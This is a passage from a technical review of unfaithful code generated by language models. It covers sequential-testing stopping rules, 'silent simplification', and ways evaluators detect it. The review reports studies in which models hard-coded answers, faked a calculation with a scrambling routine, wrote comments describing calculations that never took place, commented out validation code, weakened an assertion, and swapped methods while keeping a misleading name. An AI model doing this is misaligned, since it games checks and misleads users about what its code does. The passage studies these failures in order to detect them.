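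$$\Pr\left(|Z_k| > 1.96 \text{ for at least one } k \le 5\right) \approx 0.142.$$

In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the probability of at least one false positive when binomial, normal or exponential data are tested repeatedly as they accumulate. *Sequential Analysis*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, gives their figures as 0.142 for five equally spaced tests and 0.374 for 100. Five independent tests would produce at least one false positive 22.6% of the time ($1 - 0.95^5$). The 0.142 figure is lower because each test reuses data from earlier tests.

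The researcher therefore gets false positives nearly three times as often as intended. This fault isn't visible in the printed result, because the program calculates each p-value correctly for the data collected so far. A tester could find it by reading the loop, or by running the program many times on random data that contain no effect. In 200 such runs, the requested program would report an effect about 10 times and the altered one about 28 times.

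Stopping early can be legitimate. Many medical trials plan several analyses so that they can end as soon as the evidence is strong enough, and they use a stricter threshold than usual at each one. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that ten unadjusted tests raise the false-positive rate from 5% to nearly 20%, and that a threshold of 1.07% at each test brings it back to 5%. He also wanted trial protocols to fix the number and timing of the tests in advance. For a trial planned this way, code that tested at the right times but used a 5% threshold at each test would not follow the specification.

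### What studies of generated code have measured

No published benchmark appears to score stopping rules separately. Ding's music contracts can require a number of notes per cycle but include no obligation about when a piece ends. Trading programs come closest, because a strategy usually needs a rule for selling as well as one for buying.

*QuantCode-Bench* (Khoroshilov, Chernysh and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on turning 400 descriptions of trading strategies into programs for Backtrader, a Python library that simulates trading on past prices. Each program had to compile, run without errors and make at least one trade. Another language model then judged whether the code used the right indicators, implemented the main rules for entering and leaving a position, and was more than a generic template. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best. All its programs compiled, 77.2% made a trade,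 and 75.8% also satisfied the judge. When it could revise after each failure, for up to ten attempts, 97.5% passed.

These scores don't show how often the exit rules were right. A program that made one trade passed the trading stage even if it exited the position at the wrong time, and the judge gave one verdict on the whole strategy. Across all models, the judge rejected only about 5% of the programs that reached it. If the judge can spot wrong exits from the code, this could mean that they are rare once a program trades at all. Only 0.2% of all first attempts ran too long or never ended.

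Other trading benchmarks leave the question open for different reasons. Wang and colleagues score only the final answers to their 18,246 questions. A wrong exit usually changes a calculated return, but it may not change which of several shares performed best, so a program with the wrong exit rule can still choose the right share. One category of tasks in *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) includes explicit exit conditions but requires every strategy to be stateless, deciding from the current prices alone. This excludes rules such as "sell after 30 days", which depend on when the program bought.

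In *Backtrader-Bench* (2026), questions that added a rule such as "sell after holding N bars", where a bar is one step of price data, tended to be easy. *Backtrader-Bench* suggests that such rules add difficulty only when they interact with pending orders or with Backtrader's internal state. This fits the earlier examples of remembered state, but the benchmark uses multiple-choice questions and doesn't ask models to write programs. The sample is also small. For instance, the category on linked and moving stop orders had 15 questions, of which nine were accepted for the benchmark.

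There is even less evidence from scientific software. In *auto-psych* (2026), a language model writes psychology experiments that run in a web browser, but the model's instructions fix everything except the stimuli. The study therefore cannot show whether a model would correctly implement a rule such as "end the trial at the first key press or after two seconds".

In *BACTA-GPT*, Padmanabhan and Baker (2025) adapted OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write simulations of clinical trials, including trials that researchers analyse partway through. They tested it on four new trials, checked the results by hand and found that the code was accurate and ran successfully. With only four trials, the failure rate could still be as high as about 50%, even if every stopping decision was right. GPT-3.5 is also now several generations old.

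Existing counts of programming errors don't fill the gap either, because they tend to group faults by symptom. LeetCode, a website of programming problems, reports "Time Limit Exceeded" both for a program that would never end and for one that is merely slow. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), which used LeetCode's categories, found that this error and wrong answers together made up about 95% of failures. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) lists a function that calls itself without a clear termination condition as a memory bug, because it can exhaust the memory available for function calls. A program that stops normally at the wrong point would probably count as a wrong answer, if a test detected the error.

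A published set of training runs shows how such a fault can go unnoticed, though it is not evidence of how often language models cause one. *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026) concerns neural networks that first memorise their training examples and much later learn the general pattern. The preregistered plan was to save each network at the first epoch (one pass through the training data) at which it reached each stage. The training code instead saved it only after it had met the criterion for a sustained period, which was 499 epochs late for memorisation and 999 epochs late for the general pattern. Training was supposed to end when the network converged, or at a maximum number of epochs if it never did. An earlier draft of the paper stated that no run had reached the maximum, but 37 of the 64 had.

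## Silent simplification: easier logic in place of what was asked

A controller that starts the pump after one low reading is easier to write than one that waits for two in a row, because it doesn't have to remember the previous reading:

```python
if sensor.read() < 20:
    run_pump()
```

If a language model returns this code in answer to the four-sentence specification and presents it as the finished controller, it has made a *silent simplification*. Three conditions define the term:

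- The specification states an obligation.
- The code replaces that obligation with something easier.
- The model doesn't tell the user.

"Easier" is the least exact part of the definition, since it can mean less code, less computation or fewer ways for the program to crash. The definition also needs a standard for telling the user. A reasonable one is that the user learns which requirement the code doesn't meet before relying on it.

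*Beyond Functional Correctness* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) classifies "hallucinations" in generated code. Its largest group is "requirement conflicting", meaning code that directly contradicts the task description. Silent simplification overlaps with that group, but the group also includes contradictions that make nothing easier, such as using a dictionary's key as a value, and it excludes code that implements only some of the requirements.

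### Bugs, disclosed shortcuts and fair readings

If the specification calls for readings below 20% and the controller tests for 20% or less, the controller is wrong whenever the tank is at exactly 20%. This is an ordinary bug rather than a silent simplification, because `<=` is no easier to write than `<`.

Now suppose the model returns the single-reading controller with the message "This version reacts to one low reading; I have not implemented the two-reading rule." The code is just as unfaithful to the specification as before, but the model has disclosed the shortcut, so the user can reject it, ask for the missing rule or decide that one reading is enough.

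The specification is ambiguous and can fairly be read to permit the faithful controller with or without the line `low = 0`. Deleting the line therefore doesn't replace what was asked with easier logic, even though it makes the program shorter and the model might not mention it. Similarly, using a built-in sort instead of merge sort is a simplification of this kind only if the user required merge sort.

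### Five forms

| Form | In the pump controller | A quick test that misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped clause | No code lets a pump run finish when the ten minutes end. | Any test without a pump run in progress at that moment |
| Loosened condition | One low reading starts the pump. | A tank held at 10%, which should cause three runs |
| Placeholder | The function that checks for two low readings always returns `False`, with a note to finish it later. | A tank held at 50%, which should cause none |
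| Reduced scale | The pump runs for 3 seconds instead of 30, a setting left over from a trial. | A count of pump runs |
| Hard-coded answer | The program reports three pump runs without operating the pump. | A check of the reported number for a tank that stays low |

*CIFE* (Gunnu, Guttula and Patel, 2025) illustrates the dropped clause with a web service that registers users. The service must require a valid email address and a password of at least 12 characters, and it must store the password in scrambled form. The generated program accepts any text as an email address or password and stores the password as the user typed it. It would still register a user in a demonstration.

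Gunnu and colleagues list four requirements for this example and mark two as met, but the request also asks for the new user's number in the reply and a specific error code for duplicates. The printed program provides neither. Counting those two as separate requirements would lower the program's partial score from 50% to 33%.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of safety failures in coding agents, lists an incident in which an agent asked to fix a type error in validation code silently commented out the validation and inserted "TODO" placeholders. This removed the error message along with the check the code was meant to perform.

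### Research agents that built something simpler

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, describe a related pattern they call implementation drift. They built a system of language-model agents to carry out machine-learning research with little human help, and tried it on four research ideas. Anthropic's Claude Code wrote and ran the experiments from detailed plans. Three attempts failed, and in all three the agents had moved away from the plan towards something simpler.

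In the clearest case, a planner was supposed to search a tree of possible futures. The errors in its plans would also train a second component, which predicted how the environment would respond to each action. The code handled batches of data badly, so an hour of training completed less than 1% of the required steps, and the cloud service's time limits interrupted the work. Claude Code then abandoned the tree search and rewrote the training script around an actor-critic method, a standard approach where one network chooses actions and another estimates how good they are.

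The agent did describe the replacement strategy in its log, and presented it as preserving the core idea of training the planner and the predictor together. But the program kept a name that referred to tree search, and a separate evaluation agent called that name a misnomer. Someone who saw only the program's name and results would not have known about the change.

Disclosure was vaguer in another attempt, where the system had to fit a complex experiment about cooperation between game-playing agents into a single file. The file from one run included a note that it focused on clarity and "high-level research mechanics" rather than strong play. The file from the other run was, according to its note, a quick skeleton with a flag that controlled the heavy computation. A reader of either note would expect less than the full experiment, but would have to work out which requirements were missing.

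The placeholder in the third failed attempt was inadvertent, according to Trehan and Chopra. The agent rewrote Dreamer, an existing learning method, as a baseline, but passed it dummy rewards of zero instead of the rewards from the environment. The part of the program that estimates future rewards therefore had nothing to learn from. The baseline performed 95% below published results, so comparing the new idea with it would have been meaningless.

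These cases are good evidence that agents sometimes replace a hard method with an easier one, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens, because Trehan and Chopra observed four projects and did not count the failures systematically. The models also date from 2025.

### Answers that the program never calculated

In a much larger study, *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks*, Adikari and Herath (2026) checked generated programs for answers that the code does not calculate. They asked three inexpensive models, Gemini Flash 3, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to write a Java method for each of 992 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that each have one numerical answer. The prompt told the models to give their first attempt without validating it, and not to insert known answers in place of working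 logic.

Claude Haiku ran in two coding tools, and the other models ran in one each. Each of these four model-tool combinations received two versions of the prompt, and the resulting eight conditions produced 7,593 methods in total. Every method had exactly the required signature, the line that fixes a method's name and type. An automatic analysis then classified how each method produced its answer.

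| What the method does | Methods | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts the calculation and returns the result | 4,434 | 58.4% |
| Contains a real calculation but returns a fixed value | 246 | 3.2% |
| Returns a fixed value without any calculation | 1,280 | 16.9% |
| Returns an invented value and admits this in a comment | 317 | 4.2% |
| Returns a sentence instead of a number | 100 | 1.3% |
| Does not set an answer itself | 1,216 | 16.0% |

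Adikari and Herath count the last four groups (2,913 methods, or 38.4%) as not attempting the problem. Of these, 2,549 had no comment warning the user, and 18 had a comment describing a calculation that never took place. These counts cover only the code and exclude any warnings in the models' chat replies.

GPT-5.4 mini produced the most elaborate substitute. In 792 methods from one condition, a short routine took the problem's number, multiplied it, added to it and scrambled its bits to make a plausible-looking answer. The routine never used the content of the problem, and all 792 answers were wrong. A search for fixed values would not have found it, because it calculated a different result each time.

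The models mostly generated new fixed values rather than reproducing memorized answers. Of the 1,843 values that Adikari and Herath could compare with a published answer, 92 matched. The match rate was 44.3% for the first hundred problems, which are widely discussed online, and 0.1% from problem 401 onwards.

Most of these substitutes would fail an ordinary test because their answers are wrong. The ones that return correct answers are harder to catch. Of the 900 correct answers, 771 came from methods that attempted the calculation and 92 were remembered values. About one in ten of the programs that would have passed a test of the answer therefore contained the answer instead of a way to find it. SpecBench's memorised compiler did the same on a larger scale.

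The remaining correct answers suggest that 38.4% is somewhat too high. About 36 of them came from methods in the last row of the table, all written by GPT-5.4 mini. Some methods passed the request to code in another class, and the analysis may have missed a real calculation there.

The setting also made substitution more likely. Many of the problems are very hard, the models were small, and the prompt gave them no way to report that they couldn't solve a problem. Adikari and Herath note that allowing this might have changed the results considerably. They also ran each condition only once.

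### A laboratory plan without its time points

Simplification can affect a plan before anyone writes code. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, asked models to plan laboratory experiments from a description of the context and a list of permitted operations. One experiment examined how tumour mutations affect immunotherapy for lung cancer. The reference plan was to draw blood repeatedly over time, separate the immune cells from each sample and test them in several branches.

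OpenAI's o4-mini planned one blood draw, one separation of cells and one round of tests. Each step could look reasonable, but the experiment could no longer show how the immune cells changed during treatment. The plan omitted a timing constraint and several branches of control flow.

The evaluators judged the plan against the reference, so the loss is a silent simplification only if the description given to the model required repeated sampling. This is also a single case. Across the benchmark, the models both added unnecessary steps and left out essential ones, so a poor match with the reference does not always mean the plan was simpler.

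### How small losses add up

A model can meet nearly every obligation and still produce few programs that meet all of them. If it meets each of $k$ obligations with probability $p$, independently of the others, it meets all of them with probability $p^k$. For the pump's seven obligations and a 93% chance of meeting each one,

$$0.93^7 \approx 0.60.$$

The average partial score would be 93%, but two in five controllers would violate the specification.

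Independence here means that violating one obligation doesn't change the probability of violating another. In practice, a model that misunderstands a task may violate several obligations at once, which concentrates the failures in fewer programs. With a partial score of 93% and seven obligations per task, the strict score could range from 51%, if every unfaithful program violates exactly one obligation, to 93%, if every unfaithful program violates all seven.

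CIFE measured both scores on 1,000 Python tasks with an average of seven constraints each, on things such as error handling, permitted libraries, security and running time. The table compares the strict scores of four of the 14 models with the scores expected if each model met seven constraints independently of one another.

| Model | Partial score | Strict score if independent | Measured strict score |
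|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 96.7% | 79.1% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 92.4% | 57.6% | 65.6% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 90.8% | 51.0% | 60.7% |
| Granite 3.1 2B | 69.1% | 7.5% | 17.7% |

The measured scores are all higher than the prediction, which suggests that violations cluster. Part of the difference may arise because the number of constraints varies between tasks, and tasks with few constraints raise the average. The simple formula still gives a fair idea of how much a partial score can hide.

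According to the CIFE paper's summary, strong models exceed 90% partial adherence but reach only 39% to 66% strict adherence. That range does not match the paper's results table, where the six models above 90% partial adherence have strict scores of 58.6% to 84.0%. The 39% figure seems to belong to a model with a partial score of 82%.

These figures cover lost obligations in general and do not isolate silent simplification. A violated constraint might be an ordinary bug, and the evaluators did not record whether the model had warned the user. GPT-4o-mini, which had helped write the constraints, judged the programs by reading them rather than running them. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may lose fewer obligations, but the arithmetic applies to any model that sometimes misses one.

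### Proposed causes

One explanation is that models default to patterns from their training data. In the projects that Trehan and Chopra describe, Claude Code repeatedly used an outdated command for the cloud service despite having newer documentation. A coding model also returned several times to an abandoned library for the card game Hanabi, even after instructions to use another. When an unrelated error occurred, the model attributed it to the replacement library and switched back.

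This is direct, though observational, evidence that familiar patterns can override instructions. But a familiar solution isn't always easier. The original Dreamer program used the TensorFlow library, and the agent rewrote it in the more popular PyTorch, which created extra work and several new faults. Familiarity can therefore explain why a model departs from a specification, but not why the result is simpler.

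*Rewards for passing tests* could favour simplification more directly. Developers often train coding models by rewarding programs that pass tests. The faithful pump controller and the one that reacts to a single low reading both pass the two hurried tests described earlier, so both would earn the full reward. If the model more often succeeds in writing a working version of the easier program, training will tend to make that program more likely.

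The mechanism is plausible, but none of these studies tests it. A test would require comparing models trained with different rewards. Trehan and Chopra conjecture that training models to be agreeable encourages them to report success too readily, but this concerns how models describe their results rather than why they choose an easier method.

A third proposal is that models drop constraints when they face many at once. Gunnu and colleagues found that strict adherence falls as the number of constraints grows, but it would fall even if adding constraints made none of the others harder to meet. A model that met each constraint 93% of the time would meet three together 80% of the time and ten together only 48% of the time. To show overload, a study would have to find that the chance of meeting each individual constraint also falls.

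Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint decay*, came closer to such a test by keeping the required behaviour fixed while adding other demands. Coding agents built the same web service, with 19 operations, under increasingly strict rules. The loosest rules specified only the web framework, while stricter versions could also require layered code, a particular database and a particular library for accessing it. All these rules concern the program's structure, not its timing.

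For the eight combinations of model and agent software that did reasonably well at the start, the share of checks passed fell by an average of 30 percentage points from the loosest version to the strictest. But the agents rarely ignored the new rules. Dente and colleagues gave any program that broke a structural rule a score of zero, and removing this penalty changed the average fall by only about two points. Most failed programs started normally but gave wrong results, often because of faulty database queries.

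The study therefore shows that added demands can damage other parts of a program, but it offers little evidence that agents quietly drop the demands themselves. It also does not isolate the effect of the number of demands, because requiring a database itself makes the task harder. The two database rules caused larger average losses than the layered structure did.

The study by Adikari and Herath used two prompts. One required the solutions to a hundred problems in a single Java class, and the other required a separate class for each problem. The table gives the share of methods that did not attempt the calculation for each prompt.

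| Model and coding tool | A hundred problems per class | One problem per class |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Cursor | 28.6% | 4.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 18.9% | 16.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini in Cursor | 87.0% | 41.8% |
| Gemini Flash 3 in Cursor | 59.9% | 44.0% |

All four combinations did better with separate classes, which fits the overload explanation. But each condition was run only once, and separate classes would come out ahead in all four independent comparisons by chance one time in sixteen, so the result is suggestive, not conclusive. The two tools running Claude Haiku also differed widely, so the model alone does not determine how often substitution happens.

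*Failed debugging* is the immediate trigger with the clearest evidence. The tree search disappeared after the training run stalled, and the validation code while an agent was trying to remove an error. In the two-truck example, driving changed from parallel to sequential after violations were reported. In each case, the easier version came directly after an obstacle and removed it.

An obstacle of that kind is not necessary. Adikari and Herath told their models not to validate the code, yet more than a third of the methods made no attempt at the problem. In the condition with the scrambling routine, all of GPT-5.4 mini's real attempts were among the first 200 problems. Later Project Euler problems are generally harder, and they also came later in a long task, so the model may have stopped trying because of the difficulty, the length or both.

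### Why the code does not reveal the reason

The single-reading pump controller could come from a model that overlooked the word "consecutive", tried to write the counter and failed, or settled for a simpler rule. All three can produce the same two lines of code. Liu and colleagues often could not tell from a generated program alone whether the model had lost a requirement or reasoned badly about it, which is partly why they limited their classification to obvious contradictions.

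An astronomy program in the Shanghai benchmark is ambiguous in the same way. It had to calculate a cosmic distance by integration, which adds up infinitely many small contributions. o4-mini's program used a rough running sum instead, while GPT-4.1's called a routine that adapts its step size to keep the error small. The next step squares the distance, so a distance that is 10% too large makes that factor 21% too large. The running sum is easier, but it is unclear whether o4-mini chose it for that reason or failed to recognise that it was too inaccurate.

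Logs and comments can help, as they did when Claude Code recorded its change of strategy. But the model writes them, and they can be false, as were the 18 comments about calculations that never took place. A log may also show when a change happened but not why.

A better test is to ask the same model for the missing part alone. If it reliably writes a correct counter for two consecutive low readings, inability probably doesn't explain why its controller acted on a single reading, though it might have lost track of the rule while writing the rest of the program. Running the full request many times, with and without an obstacle such as a failing test, would show whether the obstacle makes the simplification more common.

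## How evaluators detect unfaithful code

An evaluator needs an oracle to detect unfaithful code, and detection methods differ mainly in where they get one. The table compares six methods on the three one-line faults in the pump controller described earlier: reading every 3 seconds instead of every 2, not resetting the count after a high reading, and letting the ten-minute limit cut a pump run short.

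| Method | Source of the oracle | 3-second interval | Missing reset | Pump run cut short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test per stated rule | The list of obligations | If the test records times | If a high reading separates two low ones | If a pump run overlaps the limit |
| Trace checking with a simulated clock | The obligations, applied to every event | Yes | Yes, with suitable readings | Yes, with a late pump run |
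| Relations between runs | A rule about how two runs must compare | No | Yes | Yes |
| Comparison of generated programs | Other programs for the same request | If the programs differ on it | If the programs differ on it | If the programs differ on it |
| Model checking | A formal property | If the model includes time | Yes | If the model includes time |
| Language model as judge | The model's reading of the specification and code | Likely, since the 3 is visible in the code | Less certain | Less certain |

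The entries for the language model judge are rough guesses, since no study has tested such judges on these faults. Evaluators can also plant faults in a program to check whether the tests catch them.

### One test per stated rule

If a tester writes one test for each obligation, the expected results come from the specification rather than from the code or a guess. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) measures how much this helps when a language model writes the tests.

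One experiment used small Python tasks, such as splitting a sum of money or reading Roman numerals. Each task had a short prose request that left out some edge cases, and a separate list of rules that covered them. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote 48 programs for eight tasks from the prose requests alone, and 30 failed a hidden set of handwritten tests. Sonnet then wrote new tests under several conditions, usually as many as the task had rules.

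| What the test writer received | Faulty programs caught, of 30 |
|---|---|
| The request | 0 |
| The request, with twice as many tests to write | 3 |
| The request, with an instruction to break the task into cases first | 2 |
| The request, with an instruction to test invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 |
| The request and the rules as a paragraph | 27 |
| The request and the rules as a list, with one test for each | 30 |

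Most of the difference came from knowing the rules, and presenting them as a list added little. This isn't very surprising, because the test writer with the rules had information the others lacked. The models that wrote the programs had not received the rules either, so many of the 30 programs may have been faithful to the request as written. The study therefore measures how well tests detect departures from a set of rules, not how often models break rules they have received.

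The advantage also depends on the task. On six further tasks with more obvious faults, the edge-case instruction and the list of rules each caught 40 of 42 faulty programs. On six tasks based on published standards, such as the checksum in an ISBN, the rules caught every fault and the edge-case instruction caught 32%.

Another alternative did almost as well without any rules. The test writer generated many random inputs and checked general properties, such as whether decoding an encoded value returns the original. This caught 28 of the 30 faulty programs, but two of the 15 sets of checks also rejected a correct program. They required an error for the Roman numeral IIII, although the rules forbade only invalid characters.

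Tests based on the edge-case instruction rejected correct code for the same reason. On three tasks chosen for their tricky behaviour, they did so in 33% of checks, while tests based on the rules never did.

Even with the rules, a test can use the wrong input. One rule required a chunk size of at least 1. The model tested a size of 0, which already caused an error, so it missed programs that accepted −1. Testing the pump's second obligation with the tank held at 10% has the same weakness, because it never puts a high reading between two low ones. Tests miss more faulty programs when a rule is missing. When Haeri and Ghelichi removed the rules about invalid inputs from the lists, the tests caught 6 of the 30 faulty programs.

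### Three pump runs on a simulated clock

Testing the ten-minute limit on a real clock takes ten minutes, and small delays in the computer make the recorded times vary between runs. A simulated clock is a number that the test software moves forward, so a complete run takes a fraction of a second and always gives the same trace.

```python
class Clock:
    t = 0
    def now(self):
        return self.t
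    def sleep_until(self, moment):
        self.t = max(self.t, moment)
        if self.t > 660:              # eleven minutes: something is stuck
            raise TimeoutError

class Sensor:
    def read(self):
        trace.append((clock.t, "reading"))
        level = next_level()
        clock.t += delay              # how long a reading takes
        return level
```

A stand-in pump adds the times of `on` and `off` to the same trace. Three runs then expose the three faults.

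| Run | Tank and sensor | Faithful trace | Trace with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | The level stays at 50%, and each reading takes 0.3 seconds. | Readings start 2 seconds apart, up to the ten-minute limit. | Readings start 3 seconds apart. |
| Reset | The readings are 19, 25, 25, 18 and 17%, then stay at 25%. | The pump starts after the fifth reading. | The pump starts after the fourth reading. |
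| Stopping | The level is 50% until 589 seconds, then 15%. | The pump runs from 592 to 622 seconds, and no reading follows. | The pump stops at 600 seconds. |

The same runs catch related faults. The interval run exposes the loop that sleeps for 2 seconds after each reading. The reset run uses the readings from the section on control flow, so it exposes the controller that takes its readings in pairs. The stopping run exposes the loop with `or` in place of `and`, which takes another reading at 622 seconds.

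The checks must accept any behavior the specification allows. The first reading may come immediately or after 2 seconds, so the interval check measures from the first reading, and the reset check counts readings instead of seconds. No test run includes a reading below 20% after the pump has run, so controllers pass with or without the line `low = 0`. The interval check must also require readings to continue until the limit, so that a program that takes no readings fails.

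Trace checking of this kind covers only the runs the evaluator tries. It also fails if the controller calls the computer's own sleep function instead of using the clock passed to it, and it can't reveal delays that occur only on real hardware.

### Planted faults

Mutation testing checks whether a set of tests is good enough. Testers plant small faults in a program they trust and run the tests on each altered copy. If a copy still passes, either a test is missing or the change did no harm.

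Suppose a tester makes two more faulty copies of the pump controller. One changes `runs < 3` to `runs < 4`, which allows a fourth pump run, and the other changes `< 20` to `<= 20`, so the controller treats a level of exactly 20% as low. Both copies pass all three test runs above. The earlier test with the tank held at 10% would catch the extra pump run. Replacing every 25 in the reset run with 20 would catch the wrong comparison, because the faulty copy would start the pump after the second reading.

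Some altered copies should pass. Changing `low >= 2` to `low == 2` has no effect, since the count never goes above 2. Deleting `low = 0` leaves the controller faithful, so a test that rejected this copy would be wrong. The tester has to check the specification to determine which copies should pass.

*CodeSpecBench* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used a similar idea to test checks written by language models. Fifteen models read descriptions of 2,494 programming problems and wrote code to decide which inputs and outputs are valid. A check passed only if it accepted every valid case and rejected every invalid one, and each problem had about 218 cases on average. Most of the wrong outputs came from faulty programs written by language models, so they resemble real mistakes more closely than one-character edits do.

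OpenAI's GPT-5-mini did best, with 47.0% of its checks passing. Its checks accepted all the valid cases for 82.0% of the problems but rejected all the invalid ones for only 59.7%, so they were more often too loose than too strict. On 500 issues from real software projects, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest pass rate, at 20.2%, and the checks more often rejected valid behaviour. The scoring is severe, since one wrong verdict among hundreds fails a check. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

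Imperfect checks can still help a model choose a correct program. When the open model Qwen3-32B used its own checks to choose among ten programs it had written, it chose a correct one for 73.9% of the problems, compared with 71.2% for a random choice.

### Relations that must hold between runs

A tester may know how two runs should compare without knowing the right output for either. Methods that use this knowledge go by the name of metamorphic testing. The pump controller should satisfy at least three such relations:

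- If the pump never starts, a sensor that takes 0.3 seconds gives as many readings in ten minutes as one that responds instantly.
- Putting a high reading between two low ones removes the pump run that they would have caused.
- The length of the first pump run doesn't depend on when the tank level falls.

The last two relations expose the missing reset and the shortened pump run. The first relation exposes the loop that sleeps after each reading, since that loop takes fewer readings with the slow sensor. It doesn't expose the 3-second interval, because the controller with that interval takes 200 readings with either sensor. The required interval appears only in the specification, so comparing the program with itself can't reveal it.

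Evaluators can also test the system that writes the code by rewording a request without changing its meaning, which should not change the result. *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates written laboratory protocols into a structured plan and then into code for laboratory devices. The researchers rewrote each of 50 protocols ten times, for example by converting units or replacing words, and compared the resulting plans with the plan for the original wording.

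Two language models scored this consistency out of 100, and also scored how faithful the original plans were to their protocols. For the relations between operations, such as which step depends on which, the plans scored 98.2 for consistency and 94.6 for fidelity. We would expect consistency to be higher if the system repeats some of its mistakes however the protocol is worded. A consistency check can't detect those mistakes.

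### Disagreement between generated programs

If a request has only one correct answer for each input, two programs that give different answers for the same input can't both be right. In *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) use this fact to derive a lower bound on a model's error rate without a reference program or expected outputs.

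Let $f$ be the correct function, $P_1$ and $P_2$ two programs that a model writes independently for the same request, and $X$ a random input. The *incoherence* $I$ and the error $E$ are

$$I = \Pr\big(P_1(X) \ne P_2(X)\big), \qquad E = \Pr\big(P_1(X) \ne f(X)\big).$$

The programs can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Each is wrong with probability $E$, so the probability that at least one is wrong is at most $E + E$, which gives

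$$I \le 2E.$$

If two programs disagree on 30% of inputs, for example, the error is at least 15%.

Valentin and colleagues tested the measure with 16 models on two standard sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and the researchers compared the programs' outputs on 1,000 generated inputs. Among the tasks where a model made errors, its programs disagreed on 69% in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval. Having GPT-4o write 50 programs per task instead of ten raised its figure from 72% to 81% on MBPP and from 70% to 82% on HumanEval.

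Agreement was weak evidence of correctness. On tasks where all the outputs agreed, the average error was 19% on MBPP and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 30% and 11% across all tasks. The measure was more useful for comparing models, since ranking them by disagreement gave almost the same order as ranking them by correctness.

A misreading that the programs share escapes the method completely. Suppose a share $q$ of a model's pump controllers read the sensor every 3 seconds and the rest are faithful and otherwise identical. If evaluators compare full traces, every faulty controller differs from every faithful one, so

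$$E = q \qquad \text{and} \qquad I = 2q(1-q).$$

| Share with the 3-second interval | Incoherence | Lower bound on the error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 9% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 90% | 18% | 9% | 90% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Once more than half of the programs contain the same mistake, disagreement falls as the mistake becomes more common. The bound still holds, but it becomes less informative. Using programs from several models would help only if those models didn't all misread the request in the same way.

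A higher temperature setting makes a model's output more random, so disagreement is more likely. When Valentin and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.2 to 1, GPT-4o's detection rate on MBPP rose from 54% to 81%.

The claim that the method never raises a false alarm holds only if there is a single correct answer. Pump controllers with and without the line `low = 0` would sometimes behave differently, although both are faithful. Evaluators can avoid such false alarms by comparing only behaviour that an obligation covers, but then they need a list of obligations, and the method's main attraction is that it works without one.

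### Model checking

A model checker explores every state that a simplified version of a program can reach, instead of trying a selection of inputs. For the pump controller with an instant sensor, three values determine how it responds to the readings still to come: the time, the current count of low readings, and the number of completed pump runs. Just before a reading, the time can take 300 values, the count can be 0 or 1, and the number of runs can be 0, 1 or 2. There are therefore at most

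$$300 \times 2 \times 3 = 1{,}800$$

such states, each followed by either a low reading or a high one. Exploring 3,600 steps covers all the possible sequences of readings, which are far too numerous to test one by one. If the program breaks a property, the checker returns a sequence that shows how. For the missing reset, that sequence could be as short as low, high, low.

The result applies only to the simplified version, in which sensor readings take no time. The loop that sleeps after each reading doesn't drift in that version, so the checker can't find that fault. The timer proofs by Dantas and colleagues had a similar limit.

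Someone also has to write the property in a formal language. If a language model writes it, the property may itself be unfaithful to the specification.

### Formal specifications that follow faulty code

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, used 1,403 C programs from programming contests, 903 of which gave wrong answers. They gave three models each program and its contest problem, and asked for a formal specification of the program without saying whether the program was correct. The verifier Frama-C then tried to prove that the program met the specification.

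A faulty program should fail verification against a faithful specification. If it passes, the specification may be too weak, or it may describe what the faulty code does. For the pump controller with the 3-second interval, a weak specification might say only that the controller takes readings, and one that describes the faulty code might require them every 3 seconds.

The table shows the outcomes for the 903 faulty programs. Wang and colleagues classified the specifications by running each program with its specification on up to 40 test cases.

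| Outcome | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The specification has invalid syntax. | 413 | 176 | 390 |
| It is faithful, and verification fails. | 222 | 235 | 219 |
| It is unfaithful, and verification fails anyway. | 103 | 156 | 109 |
| It follows the faulty code, and verification passes. | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| It is too weak, and verification passes. | 35 | 6 | 33 |
| The method could not classify it. | 82 | 303 | 116 |

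Only about a quarter of the faulty programs received a specification classed as faithful. The true share could be higher, especially for GPT-5.5, because a third of its specifications were unclassified. The automatic classes also agreed only moderately with human analysis of 50 specifications per model. Faulty programs rarely passed verification, but when they did, it was more often because the specification followed the code than because it was too weak.

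Failed verification is also weak evidence of a fault. The verifier could prove only 18.5% of the specifications for the 500 correct programs. That share rose to 22.7% when the models saw the code without the contest problem, probably because a specification that mirrors the code is easier to prove. Judging specifications by how many pass verification would therefore favour withholding the problem from the models.

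*LiveFMBench* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has 630 C programs, each already containing at least one assertion, a statement that must be true at a certain point in the program. Open models had to add the logical annotations that Frama-C needs to prove the assertions. Sometimes they changed the program or the assertion instead. In one case, an assertion required every element of an array to be zero, and a model rewrote it to allow some elements to be one.

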